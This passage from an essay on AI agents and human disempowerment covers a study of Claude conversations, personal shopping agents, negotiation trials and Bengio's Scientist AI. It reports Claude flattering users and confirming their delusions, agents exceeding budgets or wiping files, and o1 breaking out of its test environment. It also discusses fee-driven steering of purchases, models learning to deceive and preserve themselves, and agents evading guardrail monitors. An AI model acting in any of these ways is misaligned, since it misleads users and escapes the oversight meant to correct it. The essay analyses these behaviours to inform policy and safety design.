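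A more useful test is whether people can take back the decisions they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to do this. This is Butler's question about giving up machines, applied to government. Krook's concern about skills matters here because citizens who no longer know how to run a tax office can't easily take one back.

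### 1.5 million conversations

The disagreement about honest AI depends partly on what people want from it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had worked with Kulveit on gradual disempowerment.

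They studied what they call *situational disempowerment*, which is narrower than the loss of influence over institutions. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Someone who owns a GPS receiver and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered. But if they send a public comment drafted by AI without noticing that it misstates their view, they have been disempowered, even if they could have written the comment themselves.

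A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The severe category included conversations where Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over decisions in many parts of life.

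| Finding | Per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 76 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 48 |
| Signs that a user had taken an action against their own values | 18 |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than 10 conversations per 100,000. Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

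Claude rarely invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, users asked it to confirm what they already suspected, and it did. In some cases it told people that strangers or government agencies were persecuting them. Other users had it write their romantic messages word for word, and some regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The rates could be too low or too high. They would miss some harmed users if people who regret following advice never return to say so. But the ratings could also include false alarms. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce 50 false alarms per 100,000, most of the 76 in the table.

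In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to train an assistant. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer.

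So the flattering AI in the critic's scenario would probably find customers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because few users rate their conversations and those who do may be unusual. People also tend to rate an answer before they have seen how it turns out. In the same data, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

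None of this measures citizens' power over institutions. The study looked at single conversations with one company's assistant, so it can't show whether a ministry still responds to complaints or whether a government still needs its taxpayers. A government could ignore its citizens even if they were well informed and used AI sensibly, and some educated Kuwaitis might say theirs does.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. Before people compete with fully independent machines, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If the most successful teams are those in which the person mostly approves what the AI proposes, more and more decisions in companies and governments will reflect values that nobody on the team holds. Testing that would require following the same organisations for years and comparing what their members wanted with what the organisations did.

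## Personal agents: machines that act for one person

A *personal agent* is an AI agent that acts for one person, for example by buying, writing or negotiating. The notes on gradual disempowerment suggested that ordinary citizens could each have an AI system to represent their interests. Companies began selling something like this in September 2026, though for shopping and email rather than politics. Now that the agents Saffo called for are on sale, one question is whether a company with its own interests can supply one that is also an ally.

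### Dots and Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. Each user's agent has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it can also sign in to websites with its user's saved passwords. Muse works through its own app or WhatsApp. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) explains that users choose which other accounts it can reach, and can let it read their email without letting it send any.

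Both agents do some things unasked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy, and requests a refund once the user approves. In a demonstration at the launch, a Dot detected that its user was working through dinner and suggested two deliveries, with prices. Muse can turn a recipe that someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list. It can also negotiate, for example to sell a car or lower a bill. Ortiz had rarely found a useful job for an agent, but was amazed by what her Dot pointed out once she switched it on.

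People can understand all of this. Anyone can read a price-match policy, but few people have time to read the policy of every shop they use. These agents make up for a shortage of attention, which is a weaker reason for having them than the one Saffo gave.

The suppliers limit what the agents may do alone. OpenAI says that a Dot's unprompted research uses read-only tools, and that jobs such as changing a password stay with the user. Meta runs a second agent, called Sentinel, on the same machine as Muse, and Muse can send nothing to the internet without Sentinel's approval. Both products ask the user before buying anything. In the United States, a Dot's user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint, and the Dot never receives the card number (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).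 OpenAI expects people to delegate more of this process over time.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That is about one person in 38 after six weeks, although accounts can far outnumber active agents, as they did on Moltbook. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Many of them will never have set up a Dot, so this figure is only a rough upper limit for Dots.

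### Who pays

A Dot for personal use required a plan costing at least $100 a month until 2 December, when OpenAI added Dots to its $20 plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Muse is free for most purposes. Its larger plans cost $20 and $100 (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Muse carries no advertising. Meta plans instead to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

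A fee like this can give the supplier a reason to act against the user's interests. Suppose one shop sells a suitcase for $95 and pays Meta nothing, while another sells it for $100 and pays a 5 per cent fee. If Muse picks the second shop, Meta earns $5 and the user pays $5 more. If every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would have little reason to prefer one over another, but it would still earn more whenever people bought more. Nobody has shown that Muse steers its users this way. A supplier that charges a subscription has less reason to do so, because it earns the same whatever the agent recommends.

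The user's approval is a weak defence against steering. Suppose 40 televisions fit a user's budget, and the agent shows two of them. The user picks one, checks the price and approves the purchase with a fingerprint. That confirms that the purchase is acceptable, but nobody has reviewed the agent's decisions to reject the other 38. Sentinel can stop Muse from making a mistake or falling for a trick, but it doesn't protect the user from steering by Meta, which supplies both.

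### What a human agent owes

For centuries, people have hired agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them, and courts have worked out what those agents owe their principals. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard summary of this law for the United States. Four of the duties it describes bear directly on personal agents.

*Loyalty* means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. An agent may not secretly take money from the other side. In a case that reached Britain's Supreme Court in 2014, the firm Cedar had negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors while the seller was paying it €10 million. Cedar had not properly told the investors about the payment, and the court ruled that the money belonged to the investors. If the same rule applied to Muse, Meta would have to hand its fees to its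 users or get their informed consent. A sentence deep in the terms of service might not be enough, because a human agent seeking consent has to explain the relevant facts to the principal.

*Obedience* means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority the principal has given. Personal agents are fairly obedient, because users can block particular actions, withdraw access to an account and stop a task halfway. But a Dot also follows OpenAI's rules, just as the agents on Moltbook followed the site's checklist. OpenAI can change those rules for every user in one update, whereas a human agent's other clients can't suddenly change the agent's instructions.

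*Disclosure* means telling the principal what they would want to know. An estate agent who hears that a new railway station will open near the seller's house has to mention it before the seller accepts an offer. Muse keeps a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, which is more than most human agents provide. But a long record is a poor substitute for telling the principal the one fact that matters, and it might not show that a fee influenced the agent's choice.

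*Care* means working with the competence normal among agents in similar circumstances. An agent that wipes its user's files would fail this test. The Next Web mentions a Meta researcher whose agent did this in an experiment. An agent that bargains less well than the best one available would probably pass, because the law doesn't require everyone to hire the best.

These duties may not bind anybody when the agent is software. The *Restatement* treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a telephone, so the program has no duties. Unless the law gives machines property and rights, the duties can fall only on the company that supplies them, and it is unsettled whether Meta or OpenAI is legally its user's agent. The user's position is clearer, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can make a binding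 contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A user could therefore be bound by a bad contract and have no claim against the company that supplied the agent.

### The first offer

A loyal agent can still choose badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study how agents behave in one. Some agents represented customers who wanted a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and others represented the businesses competing to serve them. The customers' agents searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one.

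With an ideal search function, agents running on leading models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did much worse as the market grew. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

Suppose three plumbers make equally good offers. If an agent is ten times as likely to accept the first offer it receives as either of the others, the fastest plumber gets 10 jobs out of every 12, or 83 per cent. If it is thirty times as likely, the fastest plumber gets 94 per cent. Each customer would still see a reasonable quote from a real plumber and approve it. Plumbers would soon learn to spend money on faster replies instead of better work, as stock traders paid for speed before the Flash Crash.

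These were models from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer before choosing. The fault is still a useful example because it harms customers without any disloyalty and is almost impossible to notice in a single purchase. The owner of a marketplace could reduce the harm by holding all the proposals for a minute and delivering them in random order. Like the pause in Chicago, this rule would work however the agents behaved.

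### Strong bargainers and weak ones

When both sides use agents, the result also depends on which side has the better one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had language models act as buyers and sellers and negotiate the prices of real consumer products. OpenAI's o3 did best overall. GPT-3.5, the oldest model tested, earned the least as a seller and spent the most as a buyer. Some agents also broke their instructions, for example by agreeing to pay more than the buyer's budget.

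Nobody owned the goods in that experiment. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods that the company ran in December 2025.

1. A Claude model interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave.
2. Each employee got an agent with those instructions and $100 to spend.
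3. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in a channel of the office messaging system. The employees could not intervene.
4. Anthropic ran the whole market four times. In two runs every agent used Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest.
5. The employees rated the results of all four runs before learning which one was real. They then met and exchanged the goods from that run.

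In the real run, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Most participants were satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had judged his tastes correctly, but a careful human agent would have asked what he already owned.

### A folding bicycle

One of the items was a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs. In a run where every agent used Opus, the seller's agent suggested $75. The buyer's agent, whose owner had told it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, pointed to the tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. In another run, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The weaker agent cost the seller $27, or 42 per cent of the price Opus got.

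Anthropic chose that example because it was striking. On average, for the same item, a seller with Haiku received $2.68 less than one with Opus, and a buyer with Haiku paid $2.45 more. The average price was about $20, so the disadvantage was about 13 per cent for sellers and 12 per cent for buyers.

By these averages, someone with Haiku would lose about $7 on sales and $6 to $7 on purchases, or roughly $14 of a $100 budget, since the 69 participants made 186 deals and so sold and bought an average of 2.7 items each. People with Haiku also completed about two fewer deals. The price estimates could be somewhat too high, because Opus may have found better trading partners as well as bargained harder.

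If everyone had used Haiku, the two price effects would nearly have cancelled, leaving prices about 23 cents lower. The harm comes from the gap between the agents, so each person gains by getting a stronger one, but most of the price advantage disappears if everyone does so. Butler asked whether people could still give up their machines. Here the answer depends partly on what the other side has, because a shopper who decides to do without an agent can't make the seller do the same.

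In Anthropic's study, better instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. Anthropic mentions other research in which people's instructions did matter, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

### Would the seller notice?

The bicycle's owner could see the difference only because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four runs. In an ordinary sale, she would have learned that her agent had sold an old, damaged bicycle for $38, which sounds reasonable.

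Participants hardly distinguished between the models, even after seeing all the results. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus scored 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage is a little stronger than the evidence supports. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to notice. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company trading spare belongings with colleagues, and may have cared less about a few dollars than someone selling a car would. But a car seller might also fail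 to notice a bad deal, because a car has no obvious correct price and its owner will sell it only once.

Paying for a stronger agent makes most sense for people who already spend a lot. Suppose a $100 plan gave buyers the same advantage over a $20 plan that Opus had over Haiku, about 12 per cent. The extra $80 a month would pay for itself only if the buyer spent more than about $650 a month on things with negotiable prices. Most people don't, so richer people would tend to have the stronger agents and get the better prices. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers think the more expensive one is worth buying, but its results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues, who have no such product to sell.

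### Advocates and friends

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose to deal with the conflict of interest by giving users control of their agents. They expect agents supplied by the companies that run search engines, shops and social networks to increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave those platforms. They want people to have *agent advocates* instead, which would serve the user's interests even against a platform's.

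An advocate could read a social network on its user's behalf and pass on friends' posts without the advertisements and without letting the network record what the user looked at. It could also make leaving a service easier and let people decide what deserves their attention. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards that let agents work with different services, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out rival agents.

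The regulation is probably the most urgent of these. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers already ban agents, and The Next Web reports that platforms including Resy, a restaurant-booking service, have told customers not to use them. These businesses have some good reasons, such as preventing bots from booking every table. But a platform that can ban all agents could use the same power to admit only the agents that benefit it. Advocates that removed every advertisement would also take income from the sites their users rely on, so somebody would have to pay those sites another way.

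An advocate also has to be competent. A user's own agent, if it runs on a weaker model, may be loyal and still pay $2.45 too much for a $20 item. A stronger agent that steered its user to a shop charging $1 more would be disloyal, but the user would be better off with it. Many people would choose the stronger agent if they knew these figures, but they might regret it if the supplier raised its fees once they depended on it.

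Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about technology and culture, objects to thinking of agents as friends. In *Your agents are not your friends* (2025), he compares a conversation with AI to the feedback from a microphone held too close to its loudspeaker. Someone proposes a business, the AI praises the idea and offers to write a plan, and the person takes the polished plan as evidence that the idea was good. Rushkoff thinks the AI doesn't really understand the business and is only trying to please. He advises people to slow down, trust their instincts and keep interrupting.

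His claim about what AI can conceive of looks less plausible after a year in which models proved major theorems, but he is right about the flattery, which Sharma and colleagues also found. Giving the user control would not fix this, because an advocate that does whatever its user wants may also tell the user whatever they want to hear. An ally like the friend who drove to the hospital would sometimes refuse a request, for example if a drunk passenger asked to borrow the car.

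Rushkoff's remedy is good advice for someone about to invest their savings. It makes less sense for a $300 refund, because an owner who interrupts the agent at every step might as well do the job themselves.

### Judging the agent instead

People who hire an agent have to judge the agent instead of the market, and whether that is easier depends on the task. If a Dot reports that it has recovered $300, its owner can check the bank statement, which is much less work than recovering the money. If it reports that it has found the best flat in the city, the owner would have to search the city to be sure, and long searches like this are what people most need an agent for.

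Experience helps less with a machine agent than with a human one. Anthropic used all 782 deals from its four runs to estimate the price gap between its two models. Someone who made five deals a month would take 13 years to make that many, and would still have nothing to compare them with.

In one respect, though, software is easier to judge than people. Every estate agent is different, so a client learns little about their own agent from a test of another. But millions of personal agents may run on the same model, so one good test can inform all their owners. No single owner has a reason to pay for a test of 782 deals, but a consumer organisation or a regulator does.

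### Tests, duties and public agents

A test for steering would be simple to design. A tester could give an agent 1,000 shopping tasks in which the cheapest suitable product is known, and arrange for a more expensive shop to pay the agent's supplier a fee in half of them. If the agent chose the more expensive shop in 10 per cent of the tasks without a fee and 30 per cent of those with one, the fee would be the likely cause of the difference. Testers could adapt Microsoft's marketplace, which is open source.

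Such tests have two weaknesses. Suppliers update their models often, so a result may be out of date within weeks. A program may also behave better when it detects a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did until investigators exposed it in 2015. Testers could reduce both problems by buying ordinary subscriptions under ordinary names and repeating the test without warning. They would also have to test agents against one another, because Ashery and colleagues found biases in groups of agents that didn't show up in a single agent.

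Tests can detect disloyal agents, but a rule also has to forbid disloyalty. A legal duty of loyalty would require the supplier to put the user's interests ahead of its own when its agent acts for that user. American law already imposes such a duty on firms that give automated investment advice, under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, so the idea doesn't require a new kind of legal person. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting them. Their objection is a good reason to ban some sources of income, such as undisclosed fees from sellers, but a weaker reason to reject the duty, since law firms also want to make money and still have to turn away clients whose interests conflict.

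A supplier's promise is less secure than a law or a technical barrier. Meta promises that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. The Next Web pointed out at the launch that Meta could revoke this promise, and that it would remain only a policy until Meta released a planned encrypted version whose contents the company can't read. Encryption would protect a user's secrets, but it wouldn't stop the agent from preferring a shop that pays.

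Neither tests nor a duty of loyalty would help the seller of the bicycle, whose agent was honest but bargained badly. A government might help by offering everyone a capable agent, or by paying for access to one, as many countries pay for lawyers for people who can't afford them. If buyers and sellers then had equally good agents, the price differences that Anthropic measured would mostly disappear. Large companies could still buy better agents, as they now hire better lawyers than the state provides.

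A public agent would also have the government as a second principal. That matters little when it negotiates the price of a bicycle, but a person appealing against a tax bill needs an agent that the tax office doesn't run. Governments that fund legal aid usually handle the same conflict by paying independent lawyers whom the client can choose. They could do the same for software by giving people vouchers for agents from competing suppliers, all bound by the same duty of loyalty.

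## Scientist AI: the proposal to build only tools

Tests, duties and vouchers might make agents more loyal, but people could also avoid depending on loyalty by building machines that only answer questions and leave every action to people. Saffo rejected this approach when he wrote that clever tools would not be enough. The best case for it combines an argument by Daniel Dennett with a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

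### Tools and colleagues

"We're much better off with tools than with colleagues," Dennett said in Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* He doubted that making machines more human would make them more intelligent. He gave his fuller argument in *The Singularity*, his answer to the 2015 Edge question. He thought people finally understood enough of nature to control much of their own future, and were about to hand that control to machines that understood nothing. Saffo also thought people were losing control, but because the world had outgrown human understanding.

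Dennett expected people to come to rely on machines in sensible steps. It makes sense to use a calculator for long sums because it is faster than working on paper, and to use satellite navigation because it tracks a driver's position better than the driver does. If a diagnostic system has a better record than any human, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people remembered the machines' limits and kept up their own skills, but he thought both would be hard. In a 2019 essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, he suggested licensing the people who operate such systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators.

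The word "clueless" no longer fits well now that models prove major theorems. But the danger he described does not depend on machines being clueless, because a machine can be brilliant at mathematics and still judge poorly which hospital to close.

The doctor's case is a harder problem for Dennett. The diagnostic system is a tool because she judges its advice, but her judgement adds nothing if she can never risk disagreeing. The system then has an agent's authority, though nobody decided to give it any. So leaving the last step to a person isn't enough. People also need to be able to question a tool's answers and to know that it isn't steering them.

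### Intelligence without goals

Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but a program can estimate the chance of rain without preferring either outcome. They think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of AI, and they propose a system that has no goals and can do almost nothing except state probabilities.

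They call it *Scientist AI*. In their view, language models acquire goals by accident. A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive, and a model that developers then reward for answers people like may learn to please or deceive them. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what people write. It would work like this:

1. Developers convert the training text into statements that are true or false. Most become records of who said what. "The Earth is accelerating upward" would go in as a claim that the Flat Earth Society made in 2025, and only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would go in as facts.
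2. One part, the *world model*, proposes explanations of this material in terms of cause and effect. Whenever somebody claims something, one candidate explanation has to be that the claim is true.
3. Each explanation gets a weight, which depends on how simple it is and how well it predicts the material.
4. A second part, the *inference machine*, takes a question and gives the probability of an answer, averaged over the explanations according to their weights.

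Averaging over every possible explanation would take far too long, so in practice a neural network would learn to estimate the result.

### Is the mushroom safe?

Suppose a hundred forum posts call a wild mushroom delicious, and all misspell its Latin name the same way. A restaurant wants to know whether it can serve the mushroom. A language model that had only learned to continue such posts would probably call the mushroom delicious too.

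Scientist AI would have to explain the posts. Perhaps the mushroom is edible and the writers have eaten it, or perhaps it is poisonous and they all copied one bad guide. Each extra bit needed to state an explanation halves its starting weight, so if the second explanation takes two more bits, it starts with a quarter of the first's weight. But the posts share a spelling mistake, which is more likely if the writers were copying.

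| | Edible, writers have eaten it | Poisonous, writers copied a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of the shared mistake | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weight after the evidence | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a diner falls ill | 1% | 90% |

The averaged chance of illness is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 90%, or about 46%. A system that settled on one explanation would report either 1% or 90%, with no good reason for the choice. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a model that relies entirely on one of two equally good explanations fits its data as well as a model that averages both.

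The restaurant could then pay for a laboratory test. If an edible mushroom passes 90 per cent of the time and a poisonous one 10 per cent, one pass would lower the chance of illness to about 10 per cent, and a second, independent pass would lower it to about 2 per cent. The owner can see which explanation caused the worry and what evidence would settle it. A doctor using a tool like this could likewise give a specific reason for disagreeing with it.

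### Forecasts that come true

A predictor can also acquire a goal from the way developers reward it. Suppose a program forecasts bank failures and gets a reward whenever a published forecast comes true. A forecast of failure can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which makes the failure more likely. The program would learn to publish forecasts that help cause bank failures, even though nobody had told it to cause them.

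*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) forbids such rewards. Developers finalize the data before training begins, and the effects of the system's answers cannot influence that round of training. Developers may add them to the data for a later round as ordinary observations, but may not choose between versions of the system by how well each did after release.

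The last rule would be hard for a business to keep. Customers choose the products that suit them. A company that keeps developing its popular predictor and drops the unpopular one is therefore selecting for consequences, much as Butler described for machines in general.

The same paper argues mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The chance is at most *C* × *R*. If all the predictors that could result from random starting settings are grouped by how badly they fit the data, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is how many times more common training makes dangerous predictors. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

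The paper argues that both quantities should be small but doesn't measure them. It argues that *R* should be small because serious harm usually takes many steps, and the predictor would have to call each of them safe. If the predictor accidentally passed one dangerous step in a hundred, with each error independent of the others, it would pass ten in a row once in 10²⁰ attempts. But errors are often not independent. For example, one mistake about how a chemical spreads could make all ten steps look safe.

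Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by poor data, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also covers only one predictor at a time, which could matter a great deal given the group biases that Ashery and colleagues found.

### LawZero in 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero announced its launch on 3 June 2025, citing evidence that leading models were learning to deceive and to preserve themselves (LawZero, 2025). The organisation started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

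In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised much more, up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (BetaKit, 2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, but two governments may now supply most of its income.

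LawZero has not yet released a working Scientist AI. Its published research includes the safety argument, a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models. The experimenters disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often answer perfectly. LawZero is interested because a model that can detect such disturbances might also be able to detect when it is in training.

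The organisation plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, but two difficult parts of the design remain unresolved. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting text into claims and facts but gives no finished method. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the methods for weighing explanations only in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. Scientist AI is a serious, well-funded proposal, but nobody knows yet whether it will work.

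### Why buyers want agents

Even if Scientist AI works, people may prefer agents. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 and 2012 that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued in reply that such tools would lose to agents for two reasons.

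The first is economic. People who ask for directions would rather be driven to their destination. A person who has to approve each step also slows the process down, and this matters more as the machine gets faster. Suppose a programmer spends six hours writing a change to a program and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it. If a machine cuts the writing to two hours, the total falls from eight hours to four and output doubles. If the machine writes instantly, the two hours of review remain, so output can at most quadruple. Any further gain has to come from less human review.

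Branwen's second reason is that agents learn better. A medical researcher who can stop a trial early, or move patients to the treatment with the most uncertain results, learns more from the same number of patients than one who must follow a fixed plan. He adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

That last argument is sound, but it leaves out that people buy a tool partly for what it can't do. The point about learning is stronger, though learning may not require one machine that does everything. Language models get much of their knowledge from predicting existing text, and a predictor could suggest the most informative experiment and leave a person to run it. Bengio and colleagues propose something similar, in which separate code that people can inspect takes any actions.

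A more recent version of Branwen's argument is that developers may get agents even if they don't want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a company can turn an ordinary language model into a tool by calling it one, but it is a weaker objection to Scientist AI, whose developers would never reward it for getting things done.

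### Who reads the code?

Software development is the best place to test Branwen's economic argument, because programmers had an early choice between tools and agents. For years their tools suggested the next line of code, and they accepted or rejected each suggestion. A coding agent takes a request, edits many files, runs the program, corrects its own errors and submits the result.

Anthropic already relies heavily on agents. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code that the company added in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The company's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. Anthropic also estimated in a September post that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.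 This estimate is much less certain than a count of code, because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and Anthropic sells Claude.

The engineers probably don't review everything as they used to. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone who spent 11 minutes a day checking their own code in 2024 would need more than eight hours to check 45 times as much at the same pace. Either people now skim or skip much of the code, or machines do part of the checking. Some of the extra code may also be tests and experiments that need little attention.

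*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) gives a more reassuring picture. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Developers there proposed changes through *pull requests*, which colleagues review before the changes become part of the program. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

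This is good evidence that AI did not add large amounts of obviously broken code to the firm's software. But the number of changes doubled, so a steady reversal rate means twice as many reversals. The firm also reverses only the mistakes that somebody notices, and tired reviewers notice fewer. Developers who have to double their pull requests can do so partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

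So Branwen was right about what buyers would choose, but people still decide what to build, define what counts as finished, and approve the result, a role he thought they would find hard to keep. A coding agent chooses hundreds of steps that nobody reviews, yet a company that properly reviews each finished change is still using it somewhat like a tool. This works because a team can test a software change before using it and restore the old version if it fails, which isn't possible with a sent email or a launched missile.

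People keep this role because of company rules, the need for someone to answer to customers, and their own skill. Skill is the weakest of these protections, because most reviewers learned to judge code by writing it. If new programmers only approve what agents write, they may have the authority to reject code but no basis for doing so, like Dennett's doctor.

### Answers faster than decisions

A tool that answers well can still leave people with too many decisions. If an office's agents proposed 10,000 actions a day, a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 83 hours to review one day's proposals. Replacing the agents with a predictor that recommended the same actions would leave just as many to review. In a market that moves as fast as the one in the Flash Crash, even one careful decision can come too late.

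The obvious way to save time is to let a program carry out the recommendations. It would query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, report the result, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this turns Scientist AI into an agent, and that a user could do it on purpose or by accident. They rely on guardrails and laws to prevent it, since the predictor cannot determine how its owner will use an answer.

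LawZero's first product would use the predictor to monitor other companies' agents. For each action an agent proposes, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. If it blocked 1 per cent of the office's 10,000 actions, a person could review those 100 in 50 minutes. This division of work is sensible and resembles the stock market's price bands, where people set the limit and machines apply it.

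But this guardrail isn't a tool in the sense used here, because it decides on 10,000 actions a day on someone's behalf and nobody reviews the 9,900 it lets through. The first practical use of the proposal to build only tools is therefore an agent with a very narrow job. Saffo could fairly say that people needed an ally after all. Bengio could reply that a machine can more reasonably be expected to estimate harm honestly than to stay loyal in every unforeseen situation. Bengio has the better argument, provided the estimates are honest.

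Bengio and colleagues also think the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, or the agent may find a way around it. LawZero would therefore have to match companies that spend far more than C$300 million. A company might also drop a guardrail that slowed its agents down while competitors ran theirs without one. Bengio and colleagues see international agreement as the only solution to such races, and they hope it will be easier to reach once countries can get most of the benefits of AI more safely.

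### Does a tool need a character?

Some developers think that a machine with no values of its own would be more dangerous. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026, considers training a model to care only about following outside instructions. It objects that if such a model ever stopped obeying, nothing else would restrain it. Training for obedience and indifference might also affect the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended.

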